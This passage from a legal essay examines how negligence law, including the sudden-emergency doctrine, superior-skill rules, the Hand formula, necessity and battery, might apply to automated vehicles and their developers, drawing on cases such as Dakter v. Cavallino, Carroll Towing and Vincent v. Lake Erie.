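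Justices Eid and Boatright dissented. Eid found the last worry implausible because the parties had spent most of a three-day trial arguing about Johnson's speed and drinking. Boatright thought the instruction merely explained the ordinary standard to jurors and did not excuse fault. In *Wiles v. Webb* (1997), the Arkansas Supreme Court had already abolished the instruction as inherently confusing, while Arizona kept it for rare cases. Arizona's Chief Justice Zlaket would have abolished it too, pointing out that a driver who couldn't be expected to anticipate an event isn't negligent anyway.

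None of this makes the law formally stricter, and a driver in Colorado can still tell the jury that he had half a second to react. But Rice's fourth worry also applies to debates about automated vehicles, because people who argue about which way a vehicle should swerve can easily forget to ask why it was going so fast.

### A good choice or a forgivable one

Someone who has caused harm can offer a justification, arguing that the act was not wrong in the circumstances. He can instead offer an excuse, conceding that the act was wrong but denying that he deserves blame, perhaps because fear overwhelmed him. A vehicle designer can sensibly copy a justified act but should not deliberately build in one that is merely excusable.

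Officially, negligence law accepts only justifications, not excuses. *Theories of Tort Law*, an encyclopedia entry reproduced by the Sedona Conference, argues that defendants can avoid liability for fault by acting reasonably or justifiably, but that excuses make no difference. Lord Denning, for example, held the learner driver Mrs Weston liable even though he thought she was not morally at fault. If this is right, the emergency doctrine must describe what it was reasonable to do. The judges in Alaska and Colorado, including both dissenters, treated it that way.

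Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, gave excuses a larger role. He argued that courts should look only at how much risk the two parties imposed on each other and whether the defendant had an excuse. Under this approach, the taxi driver in *Cordas* would be liable unless his fear excused him, because he exposed the family to a danger they had never posed to him.

The courts' own language suggests that Fletcher had a point. In *Petefish* the Arizona judges quoted an older remark that the law recognises "the impulses of humanity when placed in dangerous positions". Feldman described Knutson's swerve as probably reflexive and approved a Pennsylvania test that reserves the instruction for spontaneous reactions made without time for reflection. A reflex is hardly a choice, so it is odd to call it reasonable. Before Colorado abolished the instruction, its courts, by contrast,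 allowed it only for drivers who had responded deliberately. Rice held that Johnson didn't qualify, partly because losing control isn't a deliberate response. Colorado required a justification, while Arizona seems to have accepted something closer to an excuse.

In California, a person isn't negligent if he took one of the courses that a "standard man in that emergency might have taken", according to a 1970 decision that Dog Bite Law quotes. If some standard people would brake and others would swerve, both choices pass. This is fair to a frightened driver, but it gives a programmer an unranked list of acceptable responses, some of which may be there only because people panic.

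I think the sudden-emergency doctrine is best read as describing reasonable conduct for someone who startles easily and thinks slowly. To apply it to an automated vehicle, one has to remove those weaknesses from the description and see how much of the allowance remains.

### Choices made months before the crash

In *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, Goodall (2016) imagines a lawsuit in 2034. A drunken man trips off the pavement at night and a driverless car kills him. The car had no time to brake, but its sensor records show it could have crossed the double yellow line and hit an empty driverless vehicle instead. The family's lawyer asks the lead software designer why it didn't swerve. Goodall writes that no court today asks a human driver this question, because the driver will have panicked and acted on instinct. In his story, courts have replaced the reasonable person with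 the "reasonable robot".

Goodall exaggerates how little courts ask of human drivers. The experts in *Lyons* argued at length about whether Jette should have steered left. But Goodall is right that a designer can't give the usual answer. He observed in an earlier paper, *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014), that engineers can decide a vehicle's response to rare situations ahead of time, "with careful thought and consideration". The allowance in section 296 existed because the driver had no time for such thought.

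In *The Reasonable Robot Standard*, Emmons (2020) argues that courts view a human driver's choice in light of the unfortunate position he was in, whereas an automated vehicle's reactions don't depend on anybody's judgement in the moment. She asks whether a programmed decision to kill one person instead of five would count as premeditated. She also cites Patrick Lin, who compares software programmed to hit one kind of object rather than another to a targeting algorithm. Emmons concludes that automated vehicles will face a different standard of care from human drivers. She wants the federal government to set it, guided by surveys of what the public values.

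A developer who writes a rule for emergencies in advance should lose the allowance for haste, and a court can hold the rule to the standard it would apply to any other considered decision about safety. Calling the rule premeditated goes too far, because a premeditated killing normally has an intended victim, while an engineer who writes a rule about swerving doesn't know who will be on the road and hopes the rule will rarely matter. Ambulance services also plan for emergencies in advance, and people usually think better of them for it.

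### What planning can't supply

A designer with months to think still can't know what will happen on a particular street. In an example from Goodall's 2014 paper, an automated vehicle is waiting in traffic when a distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 mph. The vehicle detects the approaching car and moves into the next lane, which is clear. But a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead, and the car that would have hit the vehicle may now hit her, even though moving out of the way seems like an excellent rule. The designer foresaw rear-end collisions in general but may not have foreseen this one.

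Adding more rules has limits. Goodall notes that designers would need separate rules for different levels of certainty, and that a vehicle may still respond badly to an event nobody listed. Machine learning, in which software learns from scored examples, handles new situations better, but engineers may be unable to trace why it responded as it did. A single default response, such as braking, wouldn't solve the problem either, since, as Emmons points out, braking on ice can do more damage than steering.

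Sensors also add uncertainty, because they will rarely establish for certain that the opposite lane is clear. Goodall suggests that a vehicle's confidence might be 98% or 99.99%, and that engineers must decide beforehand how much it needs before crossing the line. The required level should depend on whether the vehicle is avoiding a plastic bag or a fallen pedestrian. Traffic law gives little help in setting it. Virginia's exception lets a driver cross if the movement can be made "safely", which Goodall takes to mean that crossing is legal as long as there is no crash.

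Automated vehicles also have limited computing time. They generate a set of candidate paths and choose among them, and no processor can examine every possible path before the vehicle has to act. But a developer chooses the processor and decides which calculations come first. If the vehicle runs out of time because its software ran less urgent calculations first, the cause is a design decision that the developer had time to consider.

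The parts of the allowance need separate treatment. New York's definition, quoted by New York Appellate Digest (2015), distinguishes an emergency that leaves little or no time for thought from one that leaves a person "reasonably so disturbed" that he must act without weighing alternatives. The second kind has no equivalent in software. If a vehicle drives worse when a lot is happening around it, engineers should fix that problem. Lack of time for thought is mostly not an excuse either, because engineers can do the slow thinking beforehand. How quickly the vehicle should then react depends on whether better ability demands more care.

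The excuse of missing information partly applies to automated vehicles. Neither a person nor a machine can know whether a pedestrian will jump back, even with more time to think. But some information is missing only because of an earlier choice, such as fitting too few sensors or driving too fast past a parked van. In those cases the developer is like a speeding driver who helped cause his own emergency.

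Fewer events also count as unexpected for automated vehicles. The typical American driver crashes about once every 160,000 miles, or every 12 years, according to Goodall, so a real emergency is likely to be a surprise. Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 100 million miles by December 2025, and human drivers would have about 625 crashes over 100 million miles at that rate. A company with that much experience can hardly treat a car in the wrong lane as something nobody could have prepared for, even though Knutson could.

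### Knutson's swerve again

Knutson had a fairly strong case. He hadn't been driving carelessly, Magnusson's turn was not an ordinary hazard, and he believed that a head-on crash was imminent. He probably never compared the danger in his own lane with the danger in the next one, but the jury could forgive that because few people would have managed to.

Suppose an automated vehicle in his place estimates a 60% chance of hitting Magnusson if it brakes in its lane and a 90% chance of hitting Myhaver if it swerves, with equally severe injuries either way. Swerving is then the wrong choice. The developer can't defend it as a reflex or by arguing that many human drivers would have done the same.

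But suppose a bus hid Myhaver's pickup, and the software reasonably estimated a 5% chance of a crash in the other lane. The swerve might then be reasonable, even if the pickup appeared a moment later. The machine should get the same allowance as a person because it responded sensibly to the information it had. A court could still ask whether a better-placed sensor would have detected the pickup, and whether 5% was low enough to justify entering a lane where somebody else might be driving. The developer would have to answer both questions without citing the lack of time.

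## Does better ability demand more care?

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, or about 13.4 metres per second. The car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A human driver who needs 1.2 seconds to react covers 16 metres before the brakes come on, and hits her at about 25 mph. If software reacts in 0.3 seconds, the car covers 4 metres before braking and another 13 while braking, so it stops about 3 metres short of her. Both reaction times are assumptions, and models of human drivers give a range of figures for the human one.

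Suppose that an automated vehicle that can react in 0.3 seconds waits 1.2 seconds and hits her. Its developer may have added the delay so that the vehicle wouldn't brake sharply for every plastic bag. If a court compares the vehicle with a reasonable driver who has human reactions, the vehicle meets the standard, even though it could have stopped. The standard would excuse the vehicle on the basis of a human limit that it doesn't have. Whether negligence law has to reach this result depends on how it treats people who are more able than most.

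### Drivers with more than ordinary skill

Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, notes that the standard of care rarely varies with a person's skills. Mrs Weston, the learner driver, got no allowance for her lack of skill, but courts do take account of extra skill.

In May 2008 Dale Cavallino, a heavy-truck driver for 31 years, was driving a 65-foot truck through a junction in Elroy, Wisconsin. Ronald Dakter, coming from the opposite direction, turned left and the two collided. An expert told the jury that truck drivers learn to cut their speed by a third on wet roads, which Cavallino hadn't done. The trial judge told jurors to compare him with a reasonable truck driver who had the learning and experience of people with commercial licences. The jury put 65% of the fault on Cavallino, who appealed, arguing that every road user owes the same ordinary care and that the instruction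 had held him to a higher standard.

He lost in the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015). The judges relied partly on section 289 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which requires people to use whatever superior attention, perception, knowledge or judgment they have when recognising risks. Under section 12 of the *Restatement (Third)*, having more skill or knowledge than most people is one of the circumstances considered in deciding whether somebody acted reasonably. An official comment adds that this doesn't raise the standard above reasonable care. English courts also attribute relevant knowledge beyond the ordinary to a defendant who has it, according to Berz's *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026).

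The difference between counting a skill and raising the standard is small, and the lower appeal court feared that jurors might miss it. But the difference makes sense in the pedestrian example, where the human and the machine both have to brake as soon as they reasonably can. The machine can do so 0.9 seconds earlier, so the same care produces a better result.

Cavallino also cited older decisions from other states, including Pennsylvania's *Fredericks v. Castora* (1976), and warned that a standard tailored to each driver would have "ceaseless variations". The court answered in part that federal rules now list 20 areas of knowledge for commercial drivers, including hazard perception and emergency manoeuvres. Jurors therefore didn't have to guess what a competent trucker knows. Something similar might work for automated vehicles if testers published how quickly each model detects a pedestrian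 and brakes.

### Drivers with less than ordinary ability

Negligence law treats physical disability more generously than inexperience. Section 11 of the *Restatement (Third)* compares a physically disabled person with a reasonably careful person who has the same disability, so a blind pedestrian isn't careless for failing to see a hole in the pavement. Section 15, reprinted in *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), excuses someone who breaks a safety statute if the violation was reasonable given their disability.

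But the allowance doesn't help people who take on a task that their disability makes dangerous. In *Roberts v. Ring* (1919), a 77-year-old Minnesota motorist with poor sight and hearing ran over a seven-year-old boy. A reasonable driver could have stopped, and the court held the motorist liable, remarking that someone with his infirmities should perhaps not drive. Dorfman (2017), in *Negligence and Accommodation*, finds more broadly that courts hold defendants to a fixed amount of care but generally judge injured plaintiffs by their own abilities.

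An automated vehicle could be better than people in some respects and worse in others. It might brake in 0.3 seconds but misread a police officer's hand signals. Its developer couldn't plead that as a disability, since nobody had to send the vehicle to a junction where an officer was directing traffic. If one of its cameras fails during a trip, the vehicle should slow down, as a careful driver with one bad eye would, or stop if slowing isn't enough.

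### Skill, equipment or neither

Fast reactions and all-round sensors may not count as skills. The Wisconsin judges distinguished a trucker's abilities, which come from learning and experience, from a reasonable person's "ordinary equipment", the faculties everybody has. Software that recognises pedestrians learns from examples, but a rear camera does not. Section 289 fits the camera better, because it also requires people born with sharp eyesight to use it. However, that section concerns recognising risks, so it applies more clearly to seeing a pedestrian than to braking for her.

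A sensor seems most like equipment in the everyday sense, because someone chose and paid for it. Courts can require people to acquire equipment, such as the radio missing from the tug *T.J. Hooper*, but no court expects a motorist to train as a rally driver.

The label matters little when a vehicle failed to use the capabilities it had. A motorist with excellent brakes who applies them late can't ask the court to judge the case as if they were poor. The label matters more when the vehicle lacked a sensor that would have helped. At 30 mph, a sensor that cut the reaction time from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds would shorten the stopping distance by 2.7 metres, and the developer would have to weigh that against the sensor's price. Developers need a duty to consider better sensors as well as a duty to use the ones they fit, because under the second duty alone they could reduce their liability by fitting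 worse sensors.

*Operational Agency* (2026) avoids the puzzle by applying the superior-skill rule to the developer, whom it compares with a prudent expert in the field. This is sensible, since engineers do have special skill. It also means that the developer is at fault if the vehicle waits 1.2 seconds for no good reason. The developer might have a good reason, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, but would have to show that a shorter delay was more dangerous overall.

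### Using quick reactions to go faster

A developer could also use the advantage to let its vehicle drive faster. On the same assumptions, a human driving past parked cars at 20 mph and an automated vehicle passing them at 30 mph can both stop in roughly 17 metres. The developer might therefore argue that its vehicle is as careful at 30 mph as a cautious person is at 20.

The argument fails if the pedestrian steps out only 8 metres ahead. The human driver hits her at 20 mph, before the brakes come on. The automated vehicle has begun to brake but still hits her at about 25 mph. If it had also been doing 20 mph, it would have hit her at about 5 mph. Equal stopping distances don't make the two drivers equally safe, because a pedestrian can appear at any distance.

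The comment on section 289 requires people to use their superior qualities reasonably, but not necessarily to use all of them for safety. A vehicle that always kept to the speed of the most cautious human would waste some of its passengers' time. But it would be hard to justify using the vehicle's quicker reactions only to benefit its passengers and not pedestrians.

### Abbott's reasonable computer

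Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, would go much further and eventually judge human drivers by what machines can do. People who injure others by driving badly are judged under negligence law. If software causes the same injury, Abbott thinks its suppliers probably face strict liability, so the victim must prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. He argues that this difference discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines.

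Abbott would move machines from strict liability to negligence once the supplier proves that they are safer than people on average. The court would then examine what the computer did, not how well its engineers had designed it. Abbott compares three crane accidents. An operator who misjudges the location and drops a steel frame on a passer-by is liable in negligence. If a crane tips over in normal use because of a flaw, its manufacturer is strictly liable. If an unmanned crane's computer misjudges the location, it has made the same mistake as the operator, so Abbott would apply negligence there too. The supplier would still pay, since computers own nothing.

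This first step depends on the car's average safety. A car that is ten times safer than people in general but half as safe in the rain would still qualify, though Abbott expects its supplier would often lose cases about accidents in the rain. Victims could challenge the supplier's figures. If a company predicted one death every 200 million miles and its cars caused one every 50 million, strict liability would apply again.

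Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, the "reasonable computer" would replace the reasonable person as the benchmark for everyone. In Abbott's example, a person driving at 40 mph hits a child who runs out 150 feet ahead. The victim's lawyer shows that the same model of car, driven by software, stops in about 100 feet, and the driver is liable. Whether a human driver could also stop in time depends on a small difference in reaction time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds would stop with about 1.4 metres to spare, but one who reacts in 1.5 seconds would hit the child at about 17 mph.

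Human drivers would be exempt from the comparison if no automated alternative existed, if they couldn't get one, if it was prohibitively expensive, or if there was an overriding reason not to use it, such as a law requiring a human operator. Eventually the same benchmark would apply to machines, so a court might compare a self-driving Audi's stopping distance with a Volvo's.

Abbott considers a milder rule, under which a reasonable person would have let the car drive. He rejects it because of cases like black ice, where software that is safer in general might be worse than a human. A careful human who skidded would be liable for having chosen to drive, even though the software would probably have crashed too. Comparing how the human and the software would each have handled the ice avoids this result.

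Abbott's proposal is weakest in the period before machines become the benchmark. Where automation is still scarce or expensive, he would judge machines by the reasonable-person standard, because he doesn't want to hold them to a higher standard than human defendants. A later proposal for a "computer driver" also uses the human standard. Under that standard, the vehicle that waited 1.2 seconds might not be found negligent. A court could prevent this by applying the superior-skill rule to the computer, which Abbott already wants to treat more like a person than a product.

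### Fairness to human drivers

Under the reasonable-computer standard, a sober, attentive driver within the speed limit could brake as hard as possible and still be liable. Abbott admits that this makes people "essentially strictly liable". He replies that below-average drivers, such as the old man in *Roberts*, are already in this position, and that it would be more unfair to deny compensation to somebody a robot would not have hit.

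The comparison with *Roberts* isn't very convincing, because the old man fell short of what most motorists could do, whereas no amount of practice can give anyone a computer's reactions or the ability to see in every direction at once. A standard that no human can meet can't guide how people drive and only makes them pay for driving. There may be a good case for making human drivers pay for every injury they cause, but a legislature could require that directly without calling careful people negligent.

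Berz raises a related objection in medicine, where AI systems now outperform doctors at some diagnostic tasks. She argues that reasonableness "cannot be collapsed into statistical superiority", because a doctor's duties depend on what a human can reasonably grasp and act on. Driving is simpler in one respect, since someone who lets the car drive doesn't have to interpret its advice. But her argument still counts against blaming a human driver for not reacting like a machine.

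She also warns that better overall figures can hide systematic harm to minority groups. Abbott imagines a self-driving car that crashes less often overall but hits white cars more often. He would still hold its supplier only to the negligence standard, provided that those collisions weren't disproportionately harmful. This would be harder to accept if the car hit wheelchair users, rather than white cars, more often.

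### Who pays for the weaker incentive

Abbott concedes that strict liability gives manufacturers a stronger reason to make each machine safer, but he concludes that the law should favour wider adoption over further refinement. In his example, a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion. If each drives 10 billion miles, they cause 110 deaths in total. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, but replacing the human with a second computer of the original kind reduces it to 20.

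The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that strict liability slows adoption enough to matter. Abbott cited a forecast that driverless technology might otherwise not be widespread until the middle of the century, but Waymo reached its 100 million driverless miles without that reform. The change in the rules may also be smaller than he suggests, because some American product claims already require proof of negligence, as Chagal-Feferkorn (2019) points out in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*

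*Just Strict Liability* warns that lawmakers can give activities they favour a lenient negligence rule, which works as an economic subsidy. For automated vehicles, the people paying that subsidy would include pedestrians who could no longer recover damages. Abbott says most consumers would rather avoid an injury than improve their odds of compensation, and that they can buy insurance. But the injured pedestrian is not the consumer who bought the car. Abbott also mentions research grants and trade-in vouchers for old cars, which would encourage adoption at the taxpayer's expense without affecting the pedestrian's claim.

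### A bar that keeps rising

Reasonable care has always changed with technology, so a rising standard isn't objectionable in itself. Abbott thinks the rise would do little harm because very safe machines will seldom crash. The difficulty is deciding which machine should set the standard, and he mentions the customary, the average and the safest. If the safest machine sets it, every other company becomes liable as soon as a competitor releases a safer one, even for cars it sold years earlier. Under a customary standard, a whole industry could be slow to improve, as the tug owners were. Britain has declined to set the standard above that of a careful and competent human driver.

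Diamantis (2025) proposes a compromise in *Reasonable AI*. He thinks a purely human benchmark is too low, but that many fields have too few algorithms to compare with one another. He would therefore call an AI system negligent if it causes injuries more often than humans and AI systems doing the same task do as a group. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats this as a middle way between strict liability and ordinary negligence, because a court wouldn't have to investigate the system's inner workings.

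Suppose that humans injure five people per 10 million miles and existing automated vehicles injure one. When humans drive 90% of the miles, the combined rate is 4.6, and a new vehicle with a rate of 2 passes. When automated vehicles drive 90% of the miles, the combined rate is 1.4, and the same vehicle fails. A company could at least predict this change and plan for it.

The larger problem is that an injury rate doesn't measure conduct in a particular crash. Grady's excellent driver, who loses her case over one missed check, would win under a test like this. The maker of a vehicle with a fine record would apparently win too, even if the vehicle had just driven through a red light into a pedestrian. The test is useful for deciding whether a vehicle should be on the road at all, but it doesn't help a programmer decide when the vehicle should brake.

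### The reasonable algorithm

In *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018), Chagal-Feferkorn objected to the odd results of applying different rules to a driver and a driverless car that cause the same crash. She proposed a reasonableness standard for algorithms, like those for people and professionals. Her 2019 article limits it to systems that replace human judgement in matters with no clear right answer, leaving simpler machines under product liability. In *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021), she set out a version for courts to apply that accounts for differences in how algorithms and people decide.

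Some newer proposals focus on design instead. *Acting with AI* (2026) defines a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. The test is whether the developer built in specific safeguards, such as checks before an irreversible step, because most judges and juries lack the expertise to assess a system's outputs. An inspector could verify these safeguards before any crash. But they suit a system that can stop and consult its user, and a vehicle that may need to brake has no time to do so. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey doubt that one approach will fit every kind of AI and propose several.

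Chagal-Feferkorn's most useful idea for driving, as *Operational Agency* reports it, is that an algorithm's capacity to process information should determine what its operator has to foresee. A company whose vehicles have passed the same school thousands of times is like the scientific man in *Blyth*, who could have foreseen more than an ordinary prudent person. Its records might show that a child steps out from behind the parked cars on one trip in 2,000, nearly always between 3 and 4 p.m., which a driver who uses the street once a month can't know. If the company's vehicle drives past at 30 mph at 3:30 p.m., the company shouldn't be able to defend itself by saying that an ordinary driver would have done the same.

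## Weighing one person's risk against another's

A company whose records show how often children step out from behind parked cars still has to decide how much its vehicles should slow down for them. The Hand formula is one way to decide. Judge Learned Hand, who had ruled against the tug owners in the *T.J. Hooper* case, wrote it for another dispute about barges. In January 1944, six barges broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted their ropes. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted onto a tanker's propeller, which made a hole in the barge, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the man responsible for looking after the barge had left the day before.

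In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) judged whether a barge's owner had been careless by comparing the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable if B < P × L. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that tugs were constantly moving barges about in a busy wartime harbour, but that a bargeman sometimes has to go ashore. He concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours.

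### Twelve seconds against an injury

Numbers are easier to find for driving. Suppose a vehicle passes 200 metres of parked cars at 15 mph instead of 25. The trip takes about 12 seconds longer, which costs one passenger about 7 cents if their time is worth $20 an hour. If a serious injury costs $5 million, slowing down pays once it prevents more than about one injury in 75 million passes. *Crashing Into the Unknown* (Gurney, 2016) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency valued a life at $9.1 million in 2011. At that value, slowing down pays once it prevents more than about one death in 137 million passes.

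Suppose somebody steps out close in front of the vehicle once in 100,000 passes, and the lower speed prevents a serious injury in one in 20 of those cases. Slowing down then prevents one serious injury in 2 million passes, so it is worth $2.50 per pass. Both assumed rates are guesses, but together they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to change the answer.

The formula also helps show when a vehicle has slowed down enough. Dropping from 15 to 10 mph adds 15 seconds to the trip, worth 8 cents, and dropping from 10 to 5 mph adds another 45 seconds, worth 25 cents. Each step costs more than the one before and probably prevents fewer injuries. A queue of cars behind the vehicle raises the cost because their occupants lose time too. A developer who disputes the result has to identify which figure is wrong.

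### Who saves the time and who takes the risk

The company that failed to keep a man aboard the *Anna C* also owned the barge, so it stood to gain from its own precaution. On the street, the passengers save the 12 seconds while the child bears the risk. The formula treats these cases alike because it adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are.

Suppose a company could send its vehicles down a residential street instead of a main road. On each trip, this would lower the passengers' chance of a serious injury by two in a billion and raise the chance of seriously injuring a child by one in a billion. The formula favours the residential street, although the children who live there get nothing in return.

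Measuring every loss in money causes another problem. Gurney points out that a manufacturer who has to pay for whichever car its vehicle hits would rather hit a Toyota Camry than a Mercedes costing more than twice as much, so its software might protect the rich. He also imagines a vehicle that must either kill a person or destroy a Boeing 787, which sold for about $116 million. Software that valued a life at $9.1 million would kill the person, even if the risk of destroying the aircraft were only 10%.

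Nobody is likely to face that choice on the road, but the example shows that putting a price on injuries works badly for choosing whom to hit. The method works tolerably well for choosing a speed, when the price represents very small risks spread over many people.

### When every option endangers someone

In the Hand formula, B is the burden of taking care. For Hand's barge owner, that burden was paying wages. When a car could swerve to avoid a pedestrian but another car is coming the other way, the main burden is the danger to the oncoming driver. If a programmer enters that danger as B, the formula becomes a rule for choosing the path with the lowest expected harm.

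Under negligence law, a driver owes separate duties of care to a pedestrian and to an oncoming driver. If either is hurt, they can sue, and the court must consider whether the driver's move was reasonable given the danger to the other. Reasonable care doesn't guarantee anyone's safety, so a driver who Is careful may injure one of them and owe no damages. Myhaver lost his case for this reason after Knutson hit his pickup while avoiding a head-on crash.

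People who get into danger through their own carelessness don't lose the law's protection. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, cites an English case in which a court put 80% of the blame on a pedestrian who crossed against the lights. The driver was still liable for the rest, because drivers must keep a lookout even when the light is green. In another case, a judge put more of the blame on the driver who hit a pedestrian walking dangerously along a dual carriageway, because cars are "potentially dangerous weapons".

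In one of Gurney's examples, a school bus drifts into an automated vehicle's lane on a narrow bridge, and the vehicle can either hit the bus or drive off the bridge and kill its occupant. Gurney thinks hitting the bus would probably not be negligent, because reasonable care doesn't require a driver to sacrifice himself. But a human driver in that position is deciding about his own life, and the developer's life isn't at risk. If the vehicle may protect its occupant, the reason has to be something the developer owes the occupant.

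Santoni de Sio looks for that reason in an American case from 1842, *United States v. Holmes*, in which a ship's crew threw 14 passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge told the jurors that sailors who weren't needed to work the boat had no right to save themselves by sacrificing passengers. A robotaxi company has a similar obligation to people who pay for a ride. But everyone in the lifeboat was crew or passenger, while a pedestrian has no contract with the company and never agreed to give its passengers priority. Santoni de Sio concludes that the company must not protect its passengers by making other people less safe.

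He then asks whether a vehicle must kill its own passengers if the only alternative is to hit a pedestrian. He thinks it probably must, but that manufacturers shouldn't be allowed to program vehicles to do this, and that better roads and rules should make the choice very rare. That is good advice for road designers, but programmers still don't know how to handle the choice when it does arise.

### Breaking a rule to prevent something worse

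Some choices also involve breaking the law, as when a vehicle crosses a double yellow line to avoid a child. The defence of necessity covers such cases. Under the American test that Gurney quotes, defendants must show that they chose the lesser of two evils, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected the act to prevent it, and had no lawful alternative. Crossing the line would meet all four conditions if the vehicle couldn't stop in time, but would fail the last one if braking would have been enough.

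New York and Delaware limit the defence for people who caused the emergency. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft of American criminal law, limits it less strictly. Suppose a reckless driver must hit either two people in the road or one on the pavement, and kills the one. Under the Code, he could still be guilty of manslaughter because his recklessness led to the choice, but apparently not of murder.

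Wu (2020) finds in *Autonomous vehicles, trolley problems, and the law* that necessity, self-defence and the sudden emergency doctrine are not effective defences for a manufacturer that wants to program ethical choices. He thinks the legally safest course at present is to avoid as many collisions as possible, and that only new legislation or regulation could protect a company that did anything more elaborate.

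### Paying for a prudent choice

The law sometimes accepts that a choice was right and still makes somebody pay for the damage it caused. On 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in a storm with 50 mph winds. No tug could come out, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage.

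In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), O'Brien wrote for the Minnesota Supreme Court that the crew had shown good seamanship and that trying to leave the dock during the storm would have been highly imprudent. The shipowner still had to pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. If the ropes had broken without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the owner would have owed nothing. Two judges dissented, arguing that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. They saw no reason why replacing a worn rope should create liability when using a stronger rope from the start would not have.

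On the majority's reasoning, a company whose vehicle steers into a garden wall to save its passenger has done the right thing but must pay the owner for the wall. If the company owes nothing when its vehicle brakes carefully but hits a pedestrian, and $20,000 when it hits a wall, it has a financial reason to keep the vehicle in its lane. Santoni de Sio reports that the legal scholar George Christie would deny compensation to property owners in such cases, so that fear of the bill doesn't discourage anyone from saving a life. It would be fairer to the wall's owner to treat the failure to swerve as negligence, which would make hitting the pedestrian far more expensive.

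*Vincent* concerned damage to a dock, and nobody was hurt. Knutson also saved himself by harming someone else when he hit Myhaver's pickup, but he paid nothing. It seems odd for the law to protect a dock better than a person. The reason may be that the ship's crew acted deliberately over many hours, whereas Knutson probably acted on reflex. An automated vehicle calculates its swerve, so it is more like the ship's crew. A court that accepted this comparison could find the swerve reasonable and still make the company compensate the person the vehicle hit.

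### Killing one person to save others

Courts are much more reluctant to accept necessity as a justification for killing. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating a shipmate, although all of them would probably have died otherwise. The Queen reduced their death sentences to six months in prison.

In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die. Without the operation, both would have died within months. Santoni de Sio identifies three differences between this case and that of the sailors. The weaker twin was, through no fault of her own, preventing the other's survival. She would have died soon anyway. A court had also approved the operation in advance, after hearing from experts.

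He imagines a road crash with the first two features. Several vehicles are about to fall from a high bridge because one of them, carrying only a toddler, is out of control. An automated vehicle can save everyone else by pushing that one over the edge. He thinks a programmer who had foreseen this might be acquitted of murder, but he admits that the scenario is far-fetched and requires far more than vehicles could sense.

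Santoni de Sio gives several possible reasons why the law doesn't simply allow killing one person to save five. There may be no common scale for comparing lives, people may lack the information and time to compare them properly, or each person may have a right to life that nobody can trade against another's. Better sensors and faster computers could help only with missing information. Christie argues that if killing a bystander to save five people were legally justified, the bystander's family would have no right to interfere, and anybody could use force to stop them.

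Santoni de Sio ends with nine tentative principles for programmers. A vehicle may, and perhaps must, damage property to save people. It should not systematically hit people who would otherwise have been safe. If it can hit another vehicle instead, it should not target a pedestrian or cyclist, however carelessly that person behaved. Nor should it target the safer of two cars, because this would penalise people for buying safe cars and might discourage them from doing so. He also wants a public authority, preferably an elected one, to decide on any program that deliberately targets vehicles or people.

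A strict reading of the principle about uninvolved people would rule out swerving whenever there was any chance of hitting somebody in the other lane, but the California court in *Guyton* held that ordinary care can include swerving. The criminal cases behind the principle concern deaths that were certain or nearly so. A 1% chance of hitting an oncoming driver is the kind of risk that every driver imposes on others, and negligence law can weigh it.

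The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends its relevance against four objections, including that such cases won't happen. The trolley problem can help show which differences between people should count. But every death in the usual version is certain, so it leaves out the problem that a vehicle's software has to handle most often, which is how to weigh one person's risk against another's.

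### Steering at a chosen person

A driver who aims at someone and hits them commits battery, the civil wrong of intentionally making harmful contact with another person. The reasonable-driver standard doesn't apply to battery, because the claim depends on what the driver intended, not on how much care he took.

Under American law, people intend a result if they want it or are substantially certain that it will follow. Gurney gives the example of somebody who sets off a bomb to kill one person in an office, knowing that another person is there too. The bomber has committed battery against both. Gurney suggests that a "crafty" plaintiff could use this rule against a manufacturer. If the software makes a car hit one person to save several, the company presumably knew that the software would eventually kill somebody that way.

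Gurney thinks courts should reject the argument that a company commits battery because it is substantially certain its code will injure someone. When the programmers wrote the code, they didn't know whom it would injure, or when or where. An official comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits substantial certainty to harm to a particular victim or a small group in one area. Gurney compares the company to a baseball player, who knows that he will hit some balls into the crowd during a season but doesn't commit battery when one strikes a fan. He would leave these cases to negligence and product liability. He is also reluctant to allow punitive damages, but might accept them if a vehicle hit a baby carriage to avoid damaging itself.

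This argument seems right for a general instruction to reduce harm. It is less convincing if the software selects its victims by type, such as motorcyclists with helmets. It would be weaker still if a court treated the computer as the driver, as Abbott proposes. The court would then look at what the vehicle detected a second before the crash, when it had one particular motorcyclist in view. If the vehicle steered at her and was almost certain to hit her, it would no longer matter that the programmers had written the code years earlier.

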